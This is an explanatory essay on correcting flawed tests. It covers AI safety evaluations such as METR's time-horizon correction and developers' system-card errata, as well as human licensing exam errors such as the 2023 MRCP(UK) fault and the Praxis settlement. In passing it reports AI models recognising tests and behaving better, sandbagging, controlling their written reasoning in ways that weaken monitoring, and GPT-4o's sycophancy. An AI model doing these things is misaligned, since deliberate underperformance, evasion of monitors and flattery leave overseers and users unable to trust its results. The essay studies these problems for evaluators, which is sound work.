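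Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which reports their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes tests of several versions saved during training, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic counted the highest score any version reached. Sonnet 4.6 scored no higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, so Anthropic released it with the same protections, known as ASL-3. Relying on the assessment of Opus 4.6 saves work, but an error in it could carry over to Sonnet 4.6, much as an equating error carries over to later exams.

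The direction of an error matters more in a safety evaluation than on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a developer will add strict safeguards if a model completes at least 60% of 50 hacking tasks. The model completes 27 (54%), and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. An engineer later discovers that eight of the tasks were impossible because the target computer never started. The model solved 27 of the 42 working tasks, or 64%, so the release was a false pass. The fault lowered the model's score, which would have made it look worse than it was on a coding benchmark but made it look safer than it was on this test of dangerous abilities.

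Developers also have more reason to investigate results that make a model look bad. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable responses on hateful content is 0.868, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. When a version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a test of resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader. Both explanations may be correct. But a broken hacking task produces a low score that makes the model look safe, so developers have less reason to look for the fault.

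### METR's March 2026 correction

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do without human help. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works.

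METR has about 230 tasks, which take skilled people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, this is the Rasch formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes for this model.

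METR meant to choose the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, however, its program maximised a different quantity:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood of the results) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits. The β² term penalises steep slopes, so the fitted curves were slightly too flat. Analysts often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to avoid extreme estimates, but here it was a mistake. METR fixed it by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

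A flat curve can exaggerate a strong model's horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where its success falls to 50%. A curve through that point reaches 50% at 16 hours if its slope is 1, but at about 12.7 hours, roughly a fifth lower, if its slope is 1.2. For weak models, most tasks are too long, and a flat curve tends to make the 50% horizon too short.

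The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The mistake had also generally made 80% horizons too short. A developer would therefore have overestimated recent models if its safety threshold used the 50% horizon, and underestimated them if it used the 80% horizon.

METR's confidence intervals are much wider than the correction, often extending from about half the estimate to twice it. Whether the correction changes a decision depends on the developer's decision rule. Suppose a developer requires strict safeguards at a 50% horizon of ten hours, the correction lowers every estimate by 20%, and every interval extends from half the estimate to twice it. The developer could compare either the estimate or the upper end of the interval with the ten-hour limit.

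| Original estimate | Corrected estimate | Safeguards if the estimate decides | Safeguards if the upper end decides |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 20 hours | 16 hours | Strict before and after | Strict before and after |
| 12 hours | 9.6 hours | Strict, then ordinary | Strict before and after |
| 6 hours | 4.8 hours | Ordinary before and after | Strict, then ordinary |
| 4 hours | 3.2 hours | Ordinary before and after | Ordinary before and after |

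The correction matters only for models originally estimated at between 10 and 12.5 hours if the decision is based on the estimate, or between 5 and 6.25 hours if it is based on the upper end of the estimate's range. Using the upper end is more cautious, but a small error near the cutoff can still change the result.

A wide margin of error doesn't justify leaving a known mistake uncorrected, just as it wouldn't with a wrong answer key. This mistake also affected strong and weak models differently, which distorted comparisons between them.

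METR could make this correction from stored results, without rerunning any model. It recorded the change in a public update log and published an analysis of other choices that could matter as much. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, which is 40% lower. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, and suspects that a few tasks had a large influence on the result.

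In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better performance, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to fit failures on easy tasks. A developer who relies on a single number from this method could draw the wrong conclusion even with the March mistake fixed.

### Time Horizon 1.1 was a different test

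In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their graders had errors or models could easily cheat on them. It also moved the tests to different software and ran the models again.

GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These changes are larger than those in March, but they don't prove the old figures were miscalculated. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The new GPT-5 estimate also lies within the old interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

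Adding more long tasks made some estimates more precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, while the upper end of its interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. A developer that bases its safeguards on the upper end could therefore relax them even though the estimate rose.

To judge an old release decision, evaluators need to separate the effect of correcting the original test from the effect of expanding it. They can first repair the graders and rescore the original tasks, which shows what the original result should have been. They can then add new tasks to check whether the model is dangerous in ways the original test didn't cover. If they publish only one new total, readers can't tell whether the developer relied on a wrong result or on a correct result from a narrower test.

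### How to rerun a safety test

A rerun requires the exact version of the model that the developer released. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Of the others, some were no longer public, some needed major changes to the software that connected them to tools, and some were too weak to affect the trend. A developer can keep its own retired models, but outsiders depend on that developer for access. A model may also have changed while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch.

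Evaluators also need to know the original test conditions, and published records of these can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally reported a limit of one million tokens (short pieces of text) for one test, but the model had no limit. An outsider who repeated the test with the published limit might have got a lower score and wrongly concluded that the original score was inflated.

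The next step is to repair the test. New software can itself change the results, so METR ran its old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The intervals were wide, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores with the old software. Without this comparison, an evaluator could mistake the effect of the software for the effect of repairing the tasks.

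The evaluators then have to bring out the model's full ability by giving it the tools, instructions and attempts that a determined user would. METR tries different setups on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main test, about 1,000 runs in all. These should take about a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force restarts. People also check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

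Weak elicitation can hide a dangerous ability. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An attacker who can recognise a correct solution needs only one success. Even with every grader fixed, a rerun that allows one attempt per problem could still greatly underestimate what the attacker could achieve.

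METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware that they are being tested and behave better during tests. Capable models may also hold back on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating a test a thousand times reduces the effect of chance but not of these behaviours, because the model may recognise the test every time.

METR has improved its automated monitors for deliberate underperformance and is exploring more realistic simulations. OpenAI tried a similar approach with GPT-5.5. It had the model continue records of real coding sessions from inside the company and simulated the responses of outside tools. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it succeeded 52.5% of the time, little better than chance. Simulations this realistic should be harder for the tested model to recognise, though they cover only the kinds of work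 in the records.

After Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than recent models that it was being tested, Anthropic also used realistic test environments and a trial inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, was not sure that these steps mitigated the problem. Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by the later Claude Mythos 5.1, but it also found the model to be among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. That weakens any reassurance based on reading the reasoning.

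The developer then compares the new results with the threshold. This is difficult when the model succeeds at nearly everything in the repaired test, because the results may show only that the test is too easy to measure the model's abilities. METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

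The threshold may also have changed since the release decision. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, and the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. A developer should compare the rerun's results with the old threshold to learn whether its original decision followed its own rules, and with the new one to decide what to do now.

Finally, the developer has to revise the published report. A useful correction gives the old and new results, explains the fault and states whether the decision still stands.

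### Shortfalls that developers have reported

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four departures from the letter of its rules. It had completed its latest evaluations three days past the three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required this. Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale.

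Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was harmless, and Anthropic used the time to improve the tests. The missing elicitation methods were more serious because they could have hidden abilities. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and began to track such gaps, but it did not report repeating the tests. It also extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin, two rules it had failed to meet. Anthropic argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin confidently. Those are reasonable grounds for changing the rules, but they don't show what better tests of the existing models would have found.

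OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains why the company did not repeat its safety tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. OpenAI considered the existing results "strong proxies". That is plausible for tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but less plausible for tests of ability, because the setting is meant to solve harder problems. OpenAI did test the setting separately for biology, because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold.

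OpenAI continued this practice with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, running separate tests where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. This is a sensible way to save effort if the results for the ordinary model are sound. If a fault lowered those results, the developer might also wrongly conclude that the stronger setting did not need its own test.

The GPT-5.5 card also reports that OpenAI withdrew two evaluations until it could improve them. Both measured whether a monitor could infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. In one, the monitor did not match the answer grader, and in the other the grading was unreliable. By contrast, after updating its software for HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI recalculated older models' scores so readers can compare old and new models on the same basis.

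Anthropic lists corrections in changelogs at the front of its system cards. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly stated that the company trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic had also trained on the public test set. It replaced a chart of the contaminated public test scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on, without running the evaluation again.

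Anthropic used both rescoring and rerunning to correct Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In the single-agent results, an improved cheating detector flagged nine answers that the original detector had missed. Anthropic marked all nine wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For the multi-agent system, Anthropic hid the leaked solutions and reran 11 flagged problems. The system still solved five of them, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. If the single agent would have solved a similar share without the leaked solutions, marking all nine answers wrong made its corrected score about 0.3 points too low.

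A model that finds the answer to a hacking task through a leak may also be able to solve the task properly, so recording a failure could underestimate its abilities. Such an underestimate is cautious when a high score helps to sell a model, but less cautious on a test of dangerous abilities. A safety evaluator should therefore rerun the task instead of recording a failure.

Correcting wording can sometimes matter more than correcting a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 said Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for all future models more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first corrections to the card, Anthropic changed this to all future frontier models, to match the original promise. This wording determines which models receive a full report. Anthropic also lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, which is unlikely to affect anyone's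 decision.

In June 2026, Anthropic updated the safeguards that restrict the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing AI models and revised the system card to describe them. Readers who rely on a system card need to check its changelog, because both the safeguards and the scores can change after release.

### What to do while a rerun is pending

Before it has a new result, a developer can reduce the risk by applying the safeguards that a worse result would require, then relax them if the rerun is reassuring. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic similarly applied the measures for its automated AI research threshold to Sonnet 4.6, although it did not believe the model had crossed that threshold. A faulty low score is less dangerous when safeguards are already in place. However, the safeguards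 may block legitimate work, such as that of a biologist whose questions resemble an attacker's.

OpenAI took some precautions with its Astra model before it knew whether the model met the Critical threshold for hacking ability. In August 2026, after assessing that Astra might reach the threshold, the company paused parts of its work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI ran more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model with weaker protections.

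The developer can also restrict access by limiting the model to customers it has vetted, or by blocking only the requests affected by the faulty test. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described tiers of access in which it would relax safeguards only for trusted partners with beneficial uses. Restricting access keeps the model available for some valuable work, but it depends on the vetting, and accounts could still be stolen.

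If the danger is serious enough, the developer can withdraw the model. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions for the version still in service. Changing instructions is quick, but OpenAI notes that it has less effect than further training. Stopping a model before release is easier, since no customer depends on it yet. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds.

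All these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. The developer can remove the official download and change the licence for future versions, but it can't delete private copies or force their owners to install a new safeguard. Owners can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

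Published weights let outsiders rerun an evaluation on the exact version the developer released, even years later. But if the rerun reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can only warn people and help them defend themselves. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering a service it can switch off.

### Duties to update safety reports

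Anthropic notes that governments have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, through measures such as California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. These two measures differ in what they require when an evaluation turns out to be flawed.

Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been materially undermined. The code's examples include developments that undermine the validity of the evaluations or suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. Developers would clearly have to update the report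 if a broken test had hidden a dangerous ability, but not if it had only changed the score on an unrelated benchmark by a tenth of a point.

The code allows a reasonable time for such an update and sets no fixed deadline for finishing a rerun. Developers must generally also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, they must act, which can mean adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

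SB 53 has no equally direct rule about faulty evaluations. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Finding a fault in an old test does not modify the model, so it does not clearly trigger a new report. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a developer who honestly reported a faulty result, but it would be much harder to rely on if the developer repeated the claim after learning of the fault.

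A developer's own policy can add duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Rerunning an evaluation could lead to that conclusion. The policy sets no comparable deadline for correcting a faulty evaluation of a public model, so the correction might wait for the next Risk Report.

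In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also review some earlier decisions to use models internally and discuss whether they still appear reasonable given new information. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That check could reveal a late or missing report, but it does not cover whether a report's conclusions were right.

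## Reversing past decisions, letting them stand, or paying compensation

A developer that released an AI model after a faulty safety test can usually restrict it within days. But a new score report can't undo the effects of a wrong exam result on a doctor who may have spent more than a year building a career on it.

A corrected score shows whether a candidate met the standard on the day of the exam, but the authority has to decide whether that person should hold the licence or the job now. Someone who narrowly failed two years ago may have since learned enough to pass, and another person may already have the job of a candidate who should have passed. Many decisions also depended on interviews, references or a limited number of places, so nobody can be sure what would have happened with the right score.

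### The options for each kind of wrong decision

After a false fail, the authority can grant the licence. If it dates the licence from the day of the correction, the candidate still loses income from the delay. Suppose teachers' pay rises by $1,500 with each year of service, and an exam error delays a teacher's first job by a year. The teacher loses the first year's salary, then stays one step behind on the pay scale for as long as the scale keeps rising, which adds a loss of $15,000 over ten years.

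Backdating a teacher's licence, and the seniority that goes with it, puts the teacher on the right step of the salary scale. It doesn't replace the salary already lost or return a job that somebody else has taken. Compensation can cover those losses, but someone has to estimate the career the teacher would have had.

A false pass is harder to put right because correcting it takes something away from the person who passed. Revoking the licence protects the public immediately, but it can deprive a blameless person of their livelihood. The authority can instead require a resit, which provides current evidence of competence, and let the person work under supervision until then. California sought similar provisional licences for people who might have been wrongly failed on its bar exam. Letting the pass stand makes most sense when nobody is at risk, or when the person has since shown competence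 in other ways.

### Telling everyone who relied on the result

None of these options can begin until the decision-makers know that the score was wrong. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which NCME publishes with two other American associations, covers this in Standard 6.13. A testing organisation that finds a material error should send a corrected report, labelled as corrected, as soon as practicable to all known recipients who might otherwise base decisions on the wrong score. Without the label, a college could mistake the new score for a second attempt.

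An error is material if it could significantly change how people interpret the score, so a misspelled street name would not count. According to the commentary on the standard, people who have already made important decisions may also need to act themselves.

Correcting an error quickly can matter as much as correcting it accurately. In 2006, while many colleges were making their final admissions decisions, the College Board disclosed that about 4,000 SAT scores were too low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *October SAT Scores Were False for 4,000 Students*. Colleges could still use a corrected score then, but a few weeks later many would have had no places left.

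The duty does not cover everyone who has seen a score, because a testing organisation knows only the recipients to whom it sent scores. A candidate may have shown a certificate to an employer the organisation has never heard of. Only the candidate can tell that employer about a correction, and a candidate whose score has fallen has little reason to.

### The UK physicians' exam of September 2023

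Doctors who want to train in a medical specialty in the UK generally need a diploma called MRCP(UK), which requires two written exams and a clinical one. On 6 September 2023, 1,451 candidates sat the second written exam, known as Part 2. The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, which runs the exams, gave the wrong result to 283 candidates, almost one in five.

McLachlan (2025), in *Independent Review of the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians 2023 Assessment*, traced the fault to a file of placeholder answers. The exam had 200 questions with five options each, A to E. The online exam company's software required an answer for every question, but the Federation kept the real key to itself for security. The Federation therefore entered A for every question and normally replaced these placeholders after the exam. This time a member of staff added the right answers without removing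 the placeholders, so the scoring program accepted both A and the right answer on about 80% of the questions.

The fault should have helped weak candidates most. Suppose a candidate would normally get 60% of the questions right and spreads the wrong answers evenly over the other options. On the 160 questions where A was wrong, this candidate would miss 64 and choose A on 16 of them, gaining 16 marks. A candidate who would normally get 80% right would gain only eight. Consistent with this, McLachlan found that UK graduates' scores were more bunched together than usual.

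Candidates at test centres abroad did not get these extra marks, because their answers reached the Federation by another route. But the Federation equates each exam using only the UK candidates' results, so their inflated scores raised the pass mark slightly for everyone. The fault therefore gave false passes to 222 people who had sat the exam online and false fails to 61 who had sat it abroad.

The results contained clear warnings. Among UK graduates, 96% passed, about three standard deviations above the average of 81.2% for the previous ten exams (the standard deviation was 4.9 percentage points). The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians understated this in its own account, *MRCP(UK) Part 2 Written Exam 2023/03 Diet*, calling the pass rate "somewhat higher than usual".

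The chair of the exam board questioned the pass rate before the results went out. Staff suspected a leak, because some questions had appeared in commercial study materials in 2017. They looked for candidates who had done much better in Part 2 than in Part 1, found none, and assured the chair that the pass rate was normal variation. This check was suited to finding candidates who had seen leaked questions, but the placeholder fault had raised scores across the whole UK group.

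The average item discrimination would have been more informative, but the Federation did not routinely calculate it. It was also about three standard deviations from its usual level, which an unusually able group of candidates would not explain. By the time the full board reviewed the results in January 2024, the next exam had produced a genuinely high pass rate of 91%, which made the earlier pass rate look less strange.

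The error was found by chance a year later. Board members reviewing anchor items from a 2021 exam noticed that some answer options did not match their stored statistics. An archiving mistake had caused the mismatch without changing any results, but the discovery led staff to recheck every written exam since 2021. During this review, the person who had left the placeholders in the file found the error and reported it. The Federation announced it on 19 February 2025, 17 months after the affected exam.

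### What happened to the doctors

The Federation and the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, discussed passing candidates who scored within one standard error of measurement of the pass mark. They rejected the idea, and McLachlan agreed, because these candidates had not reached the standard. Passing them would also have been unfair to people who had failed other sittings by the same margin.

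All 222 doctors had to pass Part 2 of the MRCP(UK) examination before they could receive the diploma. Under the terms in *Supporting Doctors affected by the 2023 MRCP(UK) Part 2 examination issue*, the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians made their next two attempts free, offered up to £500 for preparation courses and removed the 2023 attempt from their records. It also refunded the original exam fee.

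The public bodies that run medical training in the four UK nations let doctors who had already started higher specialty training keep their posts. Doctors who were still applying had to leave that year's recruitment round. Those who had already been shortlisted would go straight to interview in a later round once they had passed, if they applied to the same specialty, but they were not guaranteed a job.

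The presidents of the three colleges asked the training bodies to let applicants with interviews continue, but the bodies refused. The committees representing doctors in training told the training bodies that they were "profoundly disappointed" (Royal College of Physicians, *Resident doctor committees write to appeal the decision to exclude resident doctors*, 2025).

Patient safety does not fully explain why the two groups fared differently. According to the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians' *MRCP(UK) Part 2 2023/03 Diet results issue update* (2025), the doctors posed no new risk because consultants supervised them. The training bodies evidently accepted supervision as enough for doctors already in higher training, once their supervisors had reviewed them.

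Competition is a better reason, since an applicant with a false pass could take a post from someone who had really passed, and other doctors had not applied because they knew they had failed. McLachlan reports that officials worried about legal claims from people who had lost out, but suggests that the officials should have found out how many such people there were before deciding. The result was still somewhat arbitrary, since two doctors with the same score on the same exam could be treated differently because one had applied a year earlier.

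A free resit did not put anyone back where they would have been in 2023. Many doctors told McLachlan that they had provisionally booked the next exam and cancelled it when they heard they had passed. If they had known they had failed, they would have resat within months, while the material was fresh. By 2025 some had babies, sick relatives or other exams to prepare for. McLachlan heard from about 50 of the 283 people affected. The worst affected may have been the most likely to come forward, so their accounts are better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common each was.

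Some candidates had gone on to take the clinical exam, and some believed they had completed the diploma and put its letters after their names. The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians assured them in *MRCP(UK) Part 2 2023 examination* that it would not treat this as dishonesty.

The 61 people wrongly told they had failed got their passes, but they had often already paid for more courses or used up their annual leave to study. Some had accepted jobs they wanted less, and some had considered leaving medicine.

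### The independent review's proposed time limits

The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians published McLachlan's review on 6 November 2025. In its *Federation response to independent external review of MRCP(UK) Part 2 written examination* (2025), it reported that it had already carried out some of the recommendations.

McLachlan blamed the organisation more than the person who handled the file. The colleges controlled the money that the Federation needed for better exam systems, and decisions took too long. Most of the 22 recommendations are meant to prevent another error, but McLachlan also proposed rules for people who had received a false pass.

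| Time between the wrong result and its discovery | What the person should have to do |
|---|---|
| Up to one year | Pass the same exam, with a refund and help with studying |
| One to three years | Prove the same standard in another way, such as by taking the exam in parts at times of their choice |
| More than three years | Undergo a review of their safety in practice and their continuing education |

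Under this scheme, the 222 doctors would have been in the middle group. But senior officials at the Federation, the colleges and the GMC told McLachlan there was no realistic prospect of changing the decision about resits. McLachlan thinks the authorities made their decision too quickly to consider alternatives, partly because news of the error had begun to leak.

Representatives of the colleges and the Federation objected that accepting other evidence would weaken the case for professional exams. McLachlan replied that written exams ordinarily work well, but that these doctors would not be resitting under fair conditions. This reply is persuasive for the middle group, who would still have to meet the same standard. The three-year limit is more doubtful, and McLachlan admits that any limit is arbitrary. Three years of closely supervised work may show more about a doctor's safety than an old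 exam score, but a doctor who has worked mostly alone may have little evidence to review.

The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, wanted more. Singh and Sharma (2026), in *UKRDC response to publication of review into MRCP(UK) Part 2 written examination*, called for fair financial compensation. They also reported that the training bodies had not kept posts open in the areas where affected doctors had applied, as the review had described, and that many doctors were having to move. They complained that the review did not criticise the removal of applicants from the recruitment round. McLachlan described that decision as rather rapid and perhaps not fully considered, but did not call it wrong.

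### The Praxis teaching exam

An American scoring error was simpler to correct because nobody passed who should have failed. From January 2003 to April 2004, graders marked the essays too strictly in a test for teachers of grades 7 to 12. The test was one of the Praxis exams, which ETS runs and many states use to license teachers. ETS gave nearly 27,000 of the about 40,000 people who took it in that period scores that were too low, and told 4,100 that they had failed when they had passed.

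As happened in the UK, the organization running the test, ETS, noticed odd results but accepted a plausible explanation. It attributed low scores at two sittings to factors such as differences between candidates at different times of year, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *4,000 teachers fail faulty test* (2004). *Case Involving Errors in Teacher Test Is Settled* (2006) reports that the errors came to light after a state questioned the results.

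In July 2004, ETS began calling the people it had wrongly failed. It promised refunds totaling nearly half a million dollars for test fees and study materials. Test fees alone, at $115 each for 4,100 people, come to $471,500, so the refunds can have covered little else.

The fee was a small part of some people's losses. Jacobson (2004), in *Scoring Error Clouds Hiring Of Teachers*, described Raffael Billet, a Pennsylvania teacher who had to retake the test. She passed the second time, but the school district did not hire her until days before the school year began, so she lost seniority. Paul Perrea, a former engineer in Cincinnati, had been teaching on a substitute licence with no contract for the autumn. After ETS corrected the score, Perrea quickly found a job teaching physics and biology.

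Employers also had to look for people they had treated wrongly. In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, school officials spent two days checking the files of teachers who had lost their jobs during the period. At first, more than 50 people who had wrongly failed seemed to be working or looking for work in the district. Officials found that only four had lost their jobs specifically because of the score, and reinstated those four. Many of the others had moved away or taken different positions.

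Billet and others sued, and ETS agreed to settle for $11.1 million. *ETS to Establish Fund for Damages in Teacher-Licensing-Test Mistake* (Honawar, 2006) reported that the settlement fund would cover lost wages, reduced earning capacity and other damages, and that a court-appointed official would divide it. The court for the Eastern District of Louisiana gave the settlement final approval on 31 August 2006 (*In re Educational Testing Service Praxis Principles of Learning and Teaching*, 2006). The plaintiffs' law firm, Berger Montague, gives the same settlement amount.

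People who had wrongly failed could claim about $500 each or try to prove a greater loss. If all 4,100 had taken the $500, the payments would have totaled $2.05 million, leaving about $9 million for larger claims and other costs. People who had passed with a score that was too low could also claim. A fixed payment spares people from documenting a modest loss, and the option to prove a greater one gives someone who lost a year's salary a chance to recover it.

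### Back pay in New York

In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, the test itself was flawed, so no correct score existed. New York City's school board required teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST). In 1996 the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, sued on behalf of Elsa Gulino and three other teachers. According to the group's *Federal Court Rules Against NYC Board of Ed*, the teachers had lost their permanent licences, seniority and much of their pay, although the board kept them teaching the same classes.

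A federal court ruled in 2012 that an early version of a test for teachers had a disparate impact on African-American and Latino candidates, meaning that it disadvantaged them whether or not anyone intended it. The board had also failed to prove that it had properly validated the test as relevant to the job (*Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al*, Southern District of New York, 2015). Rescoring could not fix these flaws, so the court had to estimate what each teacher would have earned without the test.

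The court considered how likely the board would have been to appoint each person if they had passed, and how long they would probably have stayed. The board wanted to apply one average reduction to everyone instead. Suppose two teachers each lost $20,000 a year, but one would have stayed for 20 years and the other for four. Individual awards would be $400,000 and $80,000. Using the average of 12 years would give each teacher $240,000. The board would pay the same total, but $160,000 would shift from the first teacher to the second.

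In January 2021, the Second Circuit appeals court upheld the individual method and the first 347 awards in *Munoz v. Board of Education*. The judges explained that individual assessment is the normal rule where it is possible. They also noted that the board had argued earlier in the case that back pay was "highly individualized".

The court resolved some uncertainties against the board because the board's discrimination had created them. That principle comes from employment discrimination law and does not automatically apply to an honest scoring mistake, but the reasoning suits other exam errors. A candidate who never applied for a job because they were wrongly failed can't prove that the employer would have hired them, and the examiners are responsible for that lack of proof.

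The Southern District of New York backdated seniority as well as pay in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2023). It based one teacher's retroactive seniority on a "counterfactual monthly service history", a month-by-month reconstruction of the job she would have had.

The sums were far larger than in the Praxis case. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, reported projected judgments of up to about $1.35 billion, plus other damages, with payments continuing until the 2028 fiscal year. *At the Cost of $1.8 Billion* (2026), an essay in *Educational Researcher*, puts the total at about $1.8 billion for more than 5,200 teachers, or roughly $346,000 each. The other damages may account for some of the difference.

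The Praxis settlement is only about $410 per person with a wrong score. Most of them had still passed, and ETS corrected the results within 18 months of the first faulty sitting. Many of the New York teachers lost pay for years, and the city was still paying them more than 25 years after the lawsuit began.

### Should a correction ever make someone worse off?

Under a hold-harmless rule, the Federation would have passed the 61 doctors it had wrongly failed and let the 222 it had wrongly passed keep their passes. Cambridge English initially proposed something similar for IELTS but, after Ofqual objected, agreed to correct results that were too high as well as those that were too low.

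The argument for the rule is that the doctors had relied on their results. The 222 doctors had done nothing wrong, and they had made decisions about work and family that they could not reverse. The examiners had the data and the chance to find the mistake, so it seems unfair to make the doctors bear the consequences. The rule may also help examiners learn of errors sooner, since candidates who notice a mistake in their favour lose nothing by reporting it.

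If mistaken passes stand, people who did not meet the standard remain qualified. McLachlan cites a substantial body of research linking low exam scores to later disciplinary action and poorer patient care, although many individuals don't fit the pattern. Candidates with the same true score who failed another sitting also have reason to object, because they have to resit while someone no better qualified keeps a pass.

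The risk of letting a mistaken pass stand depends on the size of the scoring error. In the imaginary licensing exam, the passing score is 60 and the standard error of measurement is four points. If the examiners know nothing else about a candidate, someone whose corrected score is 59 has about a 40% chance of a long-run average of 60 or more, compared with about 11% for someone whose corrected score is 55. Keeping a pass that depended on one wrong answer key is much less risky than keeping one that depended on five extra points. In the physicians' exam, the fault raised UK graduates' average score by almost 5%, so many of the false passes were probably not near misses.

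The rule is easiest to defend when the person who benefits poses no danger to others. When the College Board deleted the Toni Morrison question from the 2002 PSAT and raised scores without lowering any, the worst likely outcome was that some students had an undeserved advantage in a scholarship competition. A surgeon or airline pilot who was wrongly passed could kill someone. The reliance argument is also weaker for an AI developer that ran a faulty safety test itself, although its customers may be as blameless as the doctors.

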